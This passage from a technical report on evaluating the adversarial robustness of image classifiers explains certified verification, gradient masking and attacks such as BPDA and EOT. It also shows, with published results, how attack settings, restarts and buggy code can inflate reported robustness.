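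For a network with many layers, the simplest method is interval bound propagation. It starts with the lowest and highest value of each pixel and computes lower and upper bounds on every number inside the network, layer by layer. The method is fast, but its bounds are loose because it treats numbers that vary together as independent. Suppose two internal values, a and b, both equal a pixel that can range from 0.4 to 0.6, and the margin is a − b + 0.1. The true margin is always 0.1, but the method pairs the lowest a with the highest b and gets a lower bound of 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1. The proof fails even though the image is robust, so a failed proof, like a failed attack, is inconclusive.

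Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained networks with a mixture of interval bounds and tighter linear bounds. One of their MNIST networks is the digit classifier mentioned earlier. Its robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 in ℓ∞ is at least 93.32% (verified) and at most 93.96% (under AutoAttack), which leaves 64 of the 10,000 test images in doubt. Croce and Hein found that, among the attacks in AutoAttack, Square Attack alone lowered accuracy to 93.97%, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left it at 95.32% and FAB at 96.84%.

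Reported robust accuracy and certificates also differ in what can refute them. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, note that one adversarial example cannot refute a reported robust accuracy of, say, 60%, because the figure already allows for failures on 40% of images. A certificate covers a particular image, so a single counterexample within its radius refutes it.

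They also argue that an average hides the most vulnerable cases. To expose these, they picked training images near the decision boundary, gave them a wrong label and trained the network as usual. They then searched for small changes that would bring back the original label. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this worked for 91.10% of the relabelled images that the network had learned, whereas an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of normal images at the same budget. Part of the gap comes from the setup, because the attack on the relabelled images pushes them back towards their true class. The result gives a sense of how weak the weakest points can be, but it doesn't estimate how many ordinary images are that weak.

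### Why nobody computes the exact figure

Most image classifiers are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged (on) and replace negative ones with zero (off). If each ReLU were fixed as on or off, the network would be linear and the smallest adversarial change would be easy to find. But each ReLU can be in either state, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that checking a network with n of them can therefore require solving 2ⁿ separate linear problems. For 72 ReLUs, that is about 5 × 10²¹ problems.

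Clever methods skip most of the combinations, but probably no method is always fast. The problem is NP-complete, so an efficient general solution would also solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proved that, for the ℓ1 norm, even finding a good approximation with a guarantee of how close it is is intractable in the same sense. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) showed that, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, some networks stay hard to verify even after random noise has changed every weight, so their difficulty does not depend on precisely chosen weights.

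These results describe the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) report in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that an exact verifier could take several hours on one example for a network of 300 neurons. They also note that the time depends heavily on training, and that networks trained with certain provable bounds are much faster to verify than normally trained ones. Evaluators choose between two kinds of verifier, compared in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). A complete verifier always reaches an answer but may take exponentially long, while an incomplete one runs in reasonable time but sometimes fails to prove a true statement.

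Exact results on small networks can still answer questions about a defence that attacks leave open. Carlini, Katz and colleagues had the exact size of the smallest change that would move an image into a target class, for 35 pairs of image and target class, on both the ordinary and the adversarially trained version of their digit classifier. Adversarial training raised the average from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. For those pairs, the gain holds against every possible attack in that norm.

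### What a certificate costs

Certified training usually lowers clean accuracy, and the loss grows with the budget. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained the same seven-layer network in two ways, first by adversarial training and then by a method that also tightens interval bounds. Budgets are in ℓ∞:

| Dataset and budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
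|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial | 99.43% | 93.83% | About 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Certified | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

On handwritten digits, obtaining the certificate barely reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, it lowers clean accuracy by about 20 percentage points and accuracy under attack by five. However, the upper and lower bounds on accuracy under attack are less than one point apart, so better attacks cannot lower the score much further.

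The zeros mean that the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few to establish that the certified share is zero. Even if the verifier could certify a quarter of all images, it would fail on all ten about 6% of the time. The zeros are also not evidence that the adversarially trained networks lack robustness, because the networks may well be robust on many images where the verifier ran out of time.

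Among the methods that Melis and colleagues compare, the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 40.39%. The network that achieves it has a specialised architecture and a clean accuracy of 54.84%. Both figures are far below those of the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench, so anyone who wants a proof at this perturbation size must currently accept a much less accurate classifier.

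Randomised smoothing scales to larger images. It classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees, with high probability, that no change to the input within some ℓ2 distance will alter it. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) presents a smoothing method with a clean accuracy of 85.4% on CIFAR-10 and 72.3% on ImageNet. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 44.3% at a radius of 0.75, but no more than 12.5% at a radius of 2. On ImageNet it is 32.7% at a radius of 1.5.

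### How cross-entropy loses its gradient

Most defences have no certificate, so their scores depend on how well attacks search, and most attacks search by following the gradient. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients fail to guide an attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Researchers can cause it unintentionally. *Auto-ART* cites work that attributes masking in TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, to the choice of training settings. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable.

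The network in the report's opening case lost its gradient to rounding, and a short derivation shows how. Written in terms of the logits z, cross-entropy is

L = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Its slope with respect to the correct logit z_y is p_y − 1, and its slope with respect to any other logit zᵢ is pᵢ, where the p's are the softmax probabilities. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

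The probabilities sum to 1, so 1 − p_y equals the sum of the other pᵢ, and the formula becomes

∇ₓL = Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ (∇ₓzᵢ − ∇ₓz_y)

Each bracket is the direction that raises the score of wrong class i relative to the correct class, which is what the attacker needs. But the formula multiplies each bracket by pᵢ, and every pᵢ is close to zero when the classifier is very confident.

In exact arithmetic this would not affect FGSM or ℓ∞ PGD, which use only the sign of each entry. But in single precision, the usual format, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the correct logit leads by around 20, which removes the first term of the unsimplified formula. At a lead of about 100, the other probabilities also round to zero, so the whole gradient is zero and so are the signs these attacks use.

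A defence can reach such large margins without becoming more robust. Multiplying the logits of the three-input classifier by 1,000 leaves every prediction and every adversarial example unchanged, but it raises the margin at the original input from 0.9 to 900. The weight on the gradient drops from 0.29 to about 10⁻³⁹¹, so PGD with cross-entropy stops moving.

Croce and Hein ran this experiment in reverse on a CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and attacked each version with 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, at ε = 0.031 on 1,000 test images. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack almost completely failed. Dividing the logits by a large enough number, which changes no prediction, restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

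Their full comparison covered the whole test set, on which the network's clean accuracy was 81.30%. With cross-entropy as the loss, six versions of PGD and Auto-PGD all left accuracy at exactly 78.94%, whatever the step size. With Carlini and Wagner's logit margin as the loss, the same attacks lowered it to between 40% and 43%. Changing the step size or adding momentum doesn't help when there is no gradient to follow. Atzmon and colleagues had avoided this problem and reported a robust accuracy of 43.17%, close to the 40.22% that AutoAttack later found.

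The remedy is a loss that does not shrink as confidence grows, such as the DLR loss from the previous section. The plain logit margin scales in proportion to the logits, but this doesn't affect an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient unless the scaling is extreme. The plain margin worked better than DLR on Atzmon and colleagues' network. Across all the models Croce and Hein tested, though, it was at most 5 points better than DLR and as much as 21 points worse.

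### Steps without a usable slope

Some defences preprocess the input with an operation that has no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression or rounding colours to fewer levels. Suppose the three-input classifier first rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 0.25. Rounding leaves the original input, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), unchanged. If any value changes slightly, it still rounds to 0.5, so the gradient is zero and neither FGSM nor PGD has a direction to follow.

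Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through the network, a forward pass that calculates the output and a backward pass that calculates the slopes. BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces the awkward step with a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. If the defence g returns something close to its input, the simplest stand-in is to pretend that g does nothing:

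∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

In the example, the attacker ignores the rounding when computing the gradient, which is again (−0.87, 0.29, −0.14). One FGSM step of 0.25 leads to (0.25, 0.75, 0.25), which the rounding does not change, and the margin is −0.225 as before. The rounding had hidden the direction of the attack, but the decision boundary was still within reach.

Other steps need a different stand-in. Thermometer encoding turns a pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 with ten levels becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong. These errors tend to average out, but BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack. The forward pass must still use the real defence. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack failed completely against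 one defence and was many times less effective against another.

### Randomness and long computations

A randomised defence might resize the image by a random amount or switch off random neurons, so the classifier is slightly different every time it runs. A gradient from one run is accurate for that run but may be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over many runs instead:

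∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(f(tⱼ(x)), y)

Here t₁ to tₖ are k random draws of the defence's transformation, and E is the average over all possible draws. Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 0.1 and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single draw then gives the wrong sign 42% of the time. Averaging 25 draws lowers this to 16%, and averaging 100 lowers it to about 2%. Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step, which takes 20 times as much computation. They also found that cross-entropy worked slightly better than DLR against randomised defences, perhaps because it keeps pushing the input towards misclassification after the first error, which makes the error more likely to recur.

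Randomness also complicates the per-image rule. If a classifier gets a certain image wrong 5% of the time by chance, an evaluator who makes 20 attempts and counts any error as a success will succeed 64% of the time without changing the image. To avoid this, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful in some of their tests only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Croce and Hein ran the classifier five times on each adversarial image, kept the attack that had succeeded most often for that image, and reported the average accuracy.

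Gradients can also become too small or too unstable to use when a computation is long, even though they are mathematically correct. Some purifiers clean an image by running a neural network repeatedly, feeding each output back in. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the steps. Over 100 steps, a slope of 0.9 per step gives a product of about 0.00003, and a slope of 1.1 gives about 14,000.

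For this case Athalye and colleagues propose reparameterisation. If g is the purifier, the attacker looks for a smooth function h whose output images the purifier leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then searches over z instead of over pixels. Because the purifier doesn't change these images, the attacker can leave it out and compute the gradient of f(h(z)), which is a much shorter calculation. If the purifier finds the nearest image that a generative model can produce, that model can serve as h.

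The trick relies on the purifier searching accurately. One real purifier searched so imperfectly that it altered even images its own generative model had produced, which disrupted the attack. The usual alternative is BPDA, which skips the long computation on the backward pass. Many recent purifiers are based on diffusion models, which bring other problems that a later section covers.

### Five warning signs

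An evaluator may not know in advance that a defence masks its gradients. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if the attacks are working:

1. A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. PGD recomputes the gradient as it goes and can correct its course, so it should find at least as many errors as FGSM. If it finds fewer, it has probably got stuck.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. As noted earlier, a white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack.
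3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a lorry, so the success rate should be 100%.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Random changes mostly cancel out. If 100,000 random points within the budget include an error, a search with a working gradient should have found one easily.
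5. A larger budget does not increase the success rate. Every picture within a small budget is also within a larger one, so success can never fall as ε grows, and it should rise clearly when ε grows a lot.

The second and third signs, and the part of the fifth about success never falling, follow from the definitions if the attacks are the best possible. The rest is based on experience of how attacks normally behave. For example, the first sign could occur without any masking if someone ran PGD with too few steps to use up the budget.

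The second sign would have exposed the network in the opening case, which scored 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Croce and Hein found that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered its accuracy to 35.82%. They also describe a symptom that is not on the list: on a few defences, PGD works best with a step as large as 2ε. On most models such a large step works badly, because it can move a pixel from one end of its range to the other. For one of these defences, accuracy under PGD with the DLR loss was 54.84% with small steps and 35.15% with steps of 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect that the gradients of these defences are so unhelpful that something close to random search does better.

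A warning sign shows that an attack has failed, but it takes a better attack to show that the classifier is weak.

### Passing the checks is not enough

Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not catch every case, but many later papers treated their absence as proof that a defence does not mask gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) tested that inference on parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights and learns how much noise to add during training. The defence's inventors had checked for the five signs and found none.

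Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without the noise on 100 classes of ImageNet. Under ten steps of PGD at ε = 4/255, the ordinary network's accuracy was 50.94% and the noisy one's was 60.60%. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step, as EOT prescribes, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the ordinary network. The same reversal occurred in all 16 of their comparisons, which covered two types of network, two budgets and several ways of adding the noise.

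Popovic and colleagues relied on the inventors' own checks for most of the five signs, which leaves a gap in the evidence. Their results do confirm that the first sign was absent, because PGD lowered the noisy network's accuracy further than FGSM did (60.60% against 71.24%). The noise probably weakened the gradients without destroying them. PGD still beat FGSM, and probably random guessing, so nothing looked wrong, yet it missed about 16% of the test images that it could have fooled. The five signs are good at detecting attacks that have broken down but often miss those that are only weakened. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the list, but concede that even this may not catch everything. *Auto-ART* likewise finds no single procedure for masking that covers both deterministic and randomised models.

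The shortcut is still in use. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, argues that the detector does not mask its gradients, partly because adversarial images made on other networks had no effect while white-box attacks had a strong one. It also found that stronger white-box attacks had steadily larger effects, which is better evidence, but it tried no black-box attack that queries the detector. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tested classifiers that measure an input's similarity to the training examples. PGD was stronger than a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from random probes on all but one type of model, and the paper takes this to confirm that the others do not mask their gradients. But the black-box attack used only 16 or 32 samples per estimate, and the attack of this kind on one of Pang and colleagues' networks was still far from its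 full strength with 128. A black-box attack that weak could lose to PGD even on a model whose gradients were badly masked.

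## Controlled comparisons of attacks and settings on the same model

If evaluators keep a network fixed and change only the attack, any difference in accuracy comes from the attack. Croce and Hein did this with the four attacks in AutoAttack, running each one separately before combining the results. Four CIFAR-10 networks from their comparison show how far the attacks can disagree (accuracy in %):

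| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

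In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for the first two networks and slightly smaller, 0.031, for the other two.

Pang and colleagues' network ranks as the most robust of the four networks when Auto-PGD with cross-entropy is the only attack, with twice the measured robustness of Mądry and colleagues' network. Xiao and colleagues' network ranks first when FAB is the only attack. When all four attacks are used together, Mądry and colleagues' network ranks first and Pang and colleagues' ranks last.

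Mądry and colleagues used plain adversarial training, which adds nothing that would interfere with the network's gradients. The three gradient attacks give robust accuracies within half a percentage point of each other on this network, although they use different losses and one is a minimum-norm attack. They also succeed on nearly the same images, since all four attacks together fool only 24 more of the 10,000 test images than Auto-PGD with DLR does alone. Square Attack, which works by trial and error with 5,000 attempts, gives a robust accuracy about nine points higher. The similar results from the gradient attacks suggest that the true robust accuracy is not far below 44%, but attacks that follow the same gradients can get stuck in the same places. On the small digit classifier that Carlini, Katz and colleagues checked with an exact program, the attack found larger changes than necessary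 even though the gradients were accurate.

Pang and colleagues' and Atzmon and colleagues' networks both produce such large gaps between logits that the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero. DLR and FAB work with the logits directly, so they still have a direction to follow. Square Attack needs no gradient and also gets through, though less efficiently. Cross-entropy leaves both networks close to their clean accuracy and so hides a large difference between them: one is about as robust as Mądry and colleagues' network and the other has no robustness at all. (The 79.67% for Atzmon and colleagues' network differs slightly from the 78.94% given earlier because it comes from a separate set of runs.)

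Xiao and colleagues' network passes on only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which signals get through, which makes the output jump. The gradient gives the slope between two jumps, so it is a poor predictor of the output beyond the next jump. FAB performs worst because it uses the local slope to estimate where the boundary is. Auto-PGD also uses the slope, but it starts with large steps and keeps the best point it reaches, so it works partly by trial and error. Square Attack works entirely by trial and error and performs best. This explanation is an inference from how the layers work, unlike the rounding explanation for Atzmon and colleagues' network, which Croce and Hein confirmed by rescaling the network's logits.

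### Loss, step size and targeting

Croce and Hein also varied one setting at a time on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. They ran PGD with and without momentum at three step sizes, which makes six versions, and compared them with Auto-PGD at the same number of steps. The first row below gives the version that most often produced the lowest accuracy, which used momentum and a step of ε/4 (average accuracy in %):

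| Attack | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed-step PGD | 54.84 | 50.42 | 50.47 |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00 | 49.46 | 48.53 |

Replacing cross-entropy lowers average accuracy under attack by four to five and a half points, while replacing the fixed step size lowers it by one or two. Much of the effect of the loss comes from a few networks. Pang and colleagues' network kept 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but only 0.49% with the untargeted DLR loss. Averaged over 43 networks, that drop accounts for about two points, and Atzmon and colleagues' network adds almost another point. On Mądry and colleagues' network, untargeted DLR was a slightly weaker attack than cross-entropy (46.03% accuracy against 44.75%), even with five random starts instead of one run. The newer loss therefore mainly helps by preventing the attack from failing completely. On networks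 trained for ℓ2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 networks. It did so on 37 with the logit margin loss and on 35 with the DLR loss. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, on which an extreme step size of 2ε worked best.

More steps do not necessarily make an attack stronger. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on several adversarially trained networks, using seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few steps at all but the smallest step sizes, which did no better in the end. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss in every case and benefited from extra steps because it bases its step sizes on the total number of steps. *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (2019), a conference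 talk, advises using more than 100 steps and perhaps more than 1,000. That is a sensible minimum, but a high step count does not show that an attack is strong if the step size is wrong.

Targeting several wrong classes in turn usually strengthens an attack, but some attacks gain more than others. On one defence, it lowered accuracy under Auto-PGD by more than 12 points, but under FAB only from 38.88% to 35.41%. This is probably because untargeted FAB already compares the boundaries of all the wrong classes at every step, while Auto-PGD with DLR pushes up whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. Targeting weakened Auto-PGD on only one of 36 networks, that of Xiao and colleagues, where accuracy was 32.34% with targeting and 31.27% without it.

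### Restarts and logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed training a network to give similar logits to a clean image and its adversarial version. Two related methods take less compute and need no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing matches the logits of clean images with each other, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised ImageNet accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%.

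Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three methods with stronger settings of PGD. They trained their own networks for the two cheaper methods, because Kannan and colleagues had not released any. After trying many combinations of step size and number of steps, they added random restarts. On 1,000 handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, accuracy was as follows (in %):

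| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01, one start | 200 steps of 0.2, one start | 200 steps of 0.2, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |

The first column shows results for the default setting. For logit squeezing, the longer run with larger steps lowered accuracy by 32 points, and the restarts lowered it by another 34. For adversarial training, the same changes lowered accuracy by 2.5 and 4.7 points. Someone who ran only the default test would have concluded that logit squeezing is about three quarters as robust as adversarial training and needs a fraction of the computation.

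To see why restarts mattered so much, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss from 10,000 starting points around single images. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above −ln(0.1), or about 2.30, guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below a tenth and some other class must have a higher one. For some images, only a few starts exceeded this loss. If one start in 1,000 succeeds, 100 runs have about a 10% chance of fooling the network, and 10,000 runs are almost certain to succeed. The tight clustering of final losses that Mądry and colleagues observed does not extend to networks trained this way. The strongest setting can take two million gradient computations per image, compared with 40 for the default.

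Weak attack settings can also reverse the ranking of two defences. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, logit squeezing had 27.0% accuracy under default PGD, and adversarial training had 16.0%. With 400 larger steps and 100 starts, their accuracy fell to 1.7% and 6.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a network that Kannan and colleagues had released had 31.8% accuracy under targeted PGD with default settings, and an adversarially trained network had 25.5%. The stronger settings lowered these to 3.6% and 16.3%.

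It is less clear whether adversarial logit pairing adds anything to adversarial training. On the digits, its lead of 0.9 points is within the sampling error for 1,000 images, and combining it with full adversarial training lowered the result from 88.0% to 85.7%. On CIFAR-10, it scored 10.7% under the strongest attack, against 7.3% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the method may give some robustness, though much less than its inventors claimed, and that even this gain may come from a loss surface that is harder for attacks to search. They note that Engstrom and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet network trained with logit pairing to 0.6%.

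Default PGD was weak even on a network with useful gradients, mostly because of its settings. It left the adversarially trained digit classifier at 95.2% accuracy, while PGD with better settings lowered accuracy to 88.0%. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, lowered it to 92.9%. SPSA's advantage over default PGD resembles the second warning sign of gradient masking, because an attack without access to gradients should not win, but the advantage disappeared when PGD used better settings.

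### Networks that learn to withstand one attack

A defence can also look strong because the evaluator tests it with the same attack used to train it. FGSM is attractive for adversarial training because it needs only one extra gradient per image. The network can learn to classify the FGSM version of each image correctly either by moving the decision boundary out of the attacker's reach or by changing the loss surface so that FGSM's single step leads to an image the network still classifies correctly.

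The curved three-input classifier from an earlier section, on which FGSM failed and PGD succeeded, is an example of such bending. It classifies the FGSM version of the input correctly, so training only on that version finds no error to correct, even though an adversarial example lies within the budget.

Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, use the term catastrophic overfitting for a sudden fall in PGD accuracy to 0% on the training images during training with FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows this happening to a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Around the 13th pass through the training data, accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped sharply and accuracy under FGSM jumped. Because the network had overfitted to the attack, FGSM accuracy rose on the test images as well as the training images, so testing with FGSM on held-out images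 does not reveal the problem. The paper found the same collapse when training used a single step of DeepFool.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko, 2020) reports that the collapse can take less than one pass through the data and can occur even in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters. Wong and colleagues had started FGSM from a random point, but Andriushchenko found that this does not reliably prevent the collapse and helps mainly by making the changes to the input smaller. If each value starts at a random point between −ε and ε, moves by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign and stops at the limit, its average change is three quarters of ε. Andriushchenko's remedy, GradAlign, trains the network so that gradients at different points within the budget have similar directions. The loss is then close enough to linear for one step to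 find a strong attack.

Training with FGSM, an attack that takes little compute, can still produce a robust network if a stronger attack is used to monitor it. Wong and colleagues recommend measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopping if that accuracy collapses. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 43.21% under AutoAttack in Croce and Hein's tests, less than a percentage point below Mądry and colleagues' network.

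### The same attack in different code

Two evaluators may report the same attack but run different code. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks and found that Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with one library's code and 26% with another's. They name the number of restarts and the choice of loss as frequent causes of such differences. Some other library versions crashed because of faulty starting points or errors in numbering the classes. A defence tested with the weaker version of Auto-PGD would look more robust, and a reader who saw only the attack's name could not tell why.

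*DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019) reimplemented many attacks and defences on a single platform so that researchers could compare them on equal terms. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) examined four of the attacks and one of the defences and found a significant flaw in each. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, DEEPSEC's FGSM had a success rate of 30.4%, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same network. DEEPSEC's PGD reached 82.4%, compared with 100% in earlier work.

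Carlini also ran DEEPSEC's FGSM 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. FGSM has no random element, so the variation must come from elsewhere in the test. DEEPSEC gave no error bars, but if other attacks varied as much, two single runs would have to differ by about 19 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

DEEPSEC ranked defences by their average accuracy over all the attacks, including attacks in different norms. Carlini explains that a score of 60% would mean the defence stops 60% of attacks by someone who picks a norm at random (ℓ∞ half the time, ℓ2 45% of the time and ℓ0 5%) and then picks a random attack for that norm. No real attacker would choose attacks this way. By this measure, a weak form of adversarial training ranked above PGD adversarial training, contrary to earlier results. The averaging may not be the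 only cause, because DEEPSEC's PGD training used a network that was too small, mixed in clean images and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83.

One comparison used different numbers of images for the two attacks. Against the PGD-trained network, a one-step targeted attack succeeded on 39% of the 134 images that had already fooled an undefended network, or about 52 images, while its iterative version succeeded on 16.3% of 1,000 images, or 163. Ling and colleagues do not respond to these criticisms on their code page, where the only update notice describes restructuring the code to make it more readable and adaptable.

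The code that comes with a defence can also contain bugs. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) traced the apparent robustness of the SABRE defence to an error in its evaluation code. Correcting one line lowered SABRE's robust accuracy to 0%. Its inventors revised the defence three times, and a similarly small edit broke each revision. For the last version, Carlini added a minus sign to one of the attack's settings.

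### Checking that an attack has worked

Some of these faults are easy to detect. A larger budget should never make an attack less successful. But in DEEPSEC's results for handwritten digits, attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 succeeded less often than those with a budget of 0.2, even though 0.5 is enough to turn any picture solid grey.

Carlini also recommends comparing new attack code with existing implementations. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is a convenient reference because three different gradient attacks reduce its accuracy to between 44% and 45% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. A new gradient attack that only reduces its accuracy to 60% at the same limit probably has a bug or poor settings.

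*Indicators of attack failure* (Pintor and colleagues, 2022) proposes ways to detect and repair faults in an attack's search. Zimmermann and colleagues proposed testing an attack on a slightly modified version of the network, in which every test image has an adversarial example planted within the perturbation budget. If the attack misses the planted examples, its failure on the original network is poor evidence of robustness. An attack that finds them could still miss adversarial examples in the original network, which may be harder to find.

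*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) concludes that the loss curves recorded during an attack do not reliably indicate robustness. Durgule ran 20 steps of PGD on small networks that classify images of clothing. Two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. This is weaker evidence for the conclusion than it appears, because the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the accuracies were also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%. The results do show that accuracy under attack at one budget can be a poor guide to accuracy at twice that budget.

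Another of Durgule's measurements supports the conclusion better. At the first step, with ε = 0.1, the similarity between successive gradients (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions) averaged 0.76 on one network and 0.20 on the other. The networks' accuracies at that ε differed by only two points, so a steady gradient direction was not a sign of greater robustness. The study covers only one dataset and one small type of network.

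### Settings that do not carry over

The best settings depend on the network, so an evaluator cannot reuse the same ones for every network. In *Testing the limits*, Zarras, Kollarou and colleagues (2025) ran FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on five types of image classifier and concluded that each type needs its own choice of attack and settings.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) measured how poorly attack settings transfer between agents in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agents control simulated robots, and the attacker slightly alters their sensor readings. The attacker is also a trained program, so its strength depends on its own training settings. Andam and colleagues trained six defended agents, attacked each with 432 versions of one attack, and identified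 the strongest 5% for each agent. These sets overlapped little, so a version tuned against one agent was often ineffective against another. The study used 2,328 attackers per agent, compared with between 30 and 200 in typical earlier studies.

Andam and colleagues also found a case in which averaging over attacks ranked the wrong agent first. One of the five agents never failed catastrophically under any of the 432 attacks, but both the mean and the median favoured another agent that did fail catastrophically under some of them. Andam and colleagues prefer to use the lowest score, or the average over the worst few percent of attacks. The percentage chosen can also affect the result. On one simulated robot, their own defence did better than a rival over the worst 2% of attacks but worse over larger shares.

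How attacks rank on one network is therefore a poor guide to how they rank on another. Square Attack is the weakest of the four attacks in the opening table on Mądry and colleagues' network but the strongest on Xiao and colleagues'. Even the lowest accuracy in such a comparison is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The longer run of Square Attack described earlier reduced accuracy on Xiao and colleagues' network well below the 18.50% in the table, and none of the four attacks uses how that network works.

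## Recovery experiments on stored adversarial images

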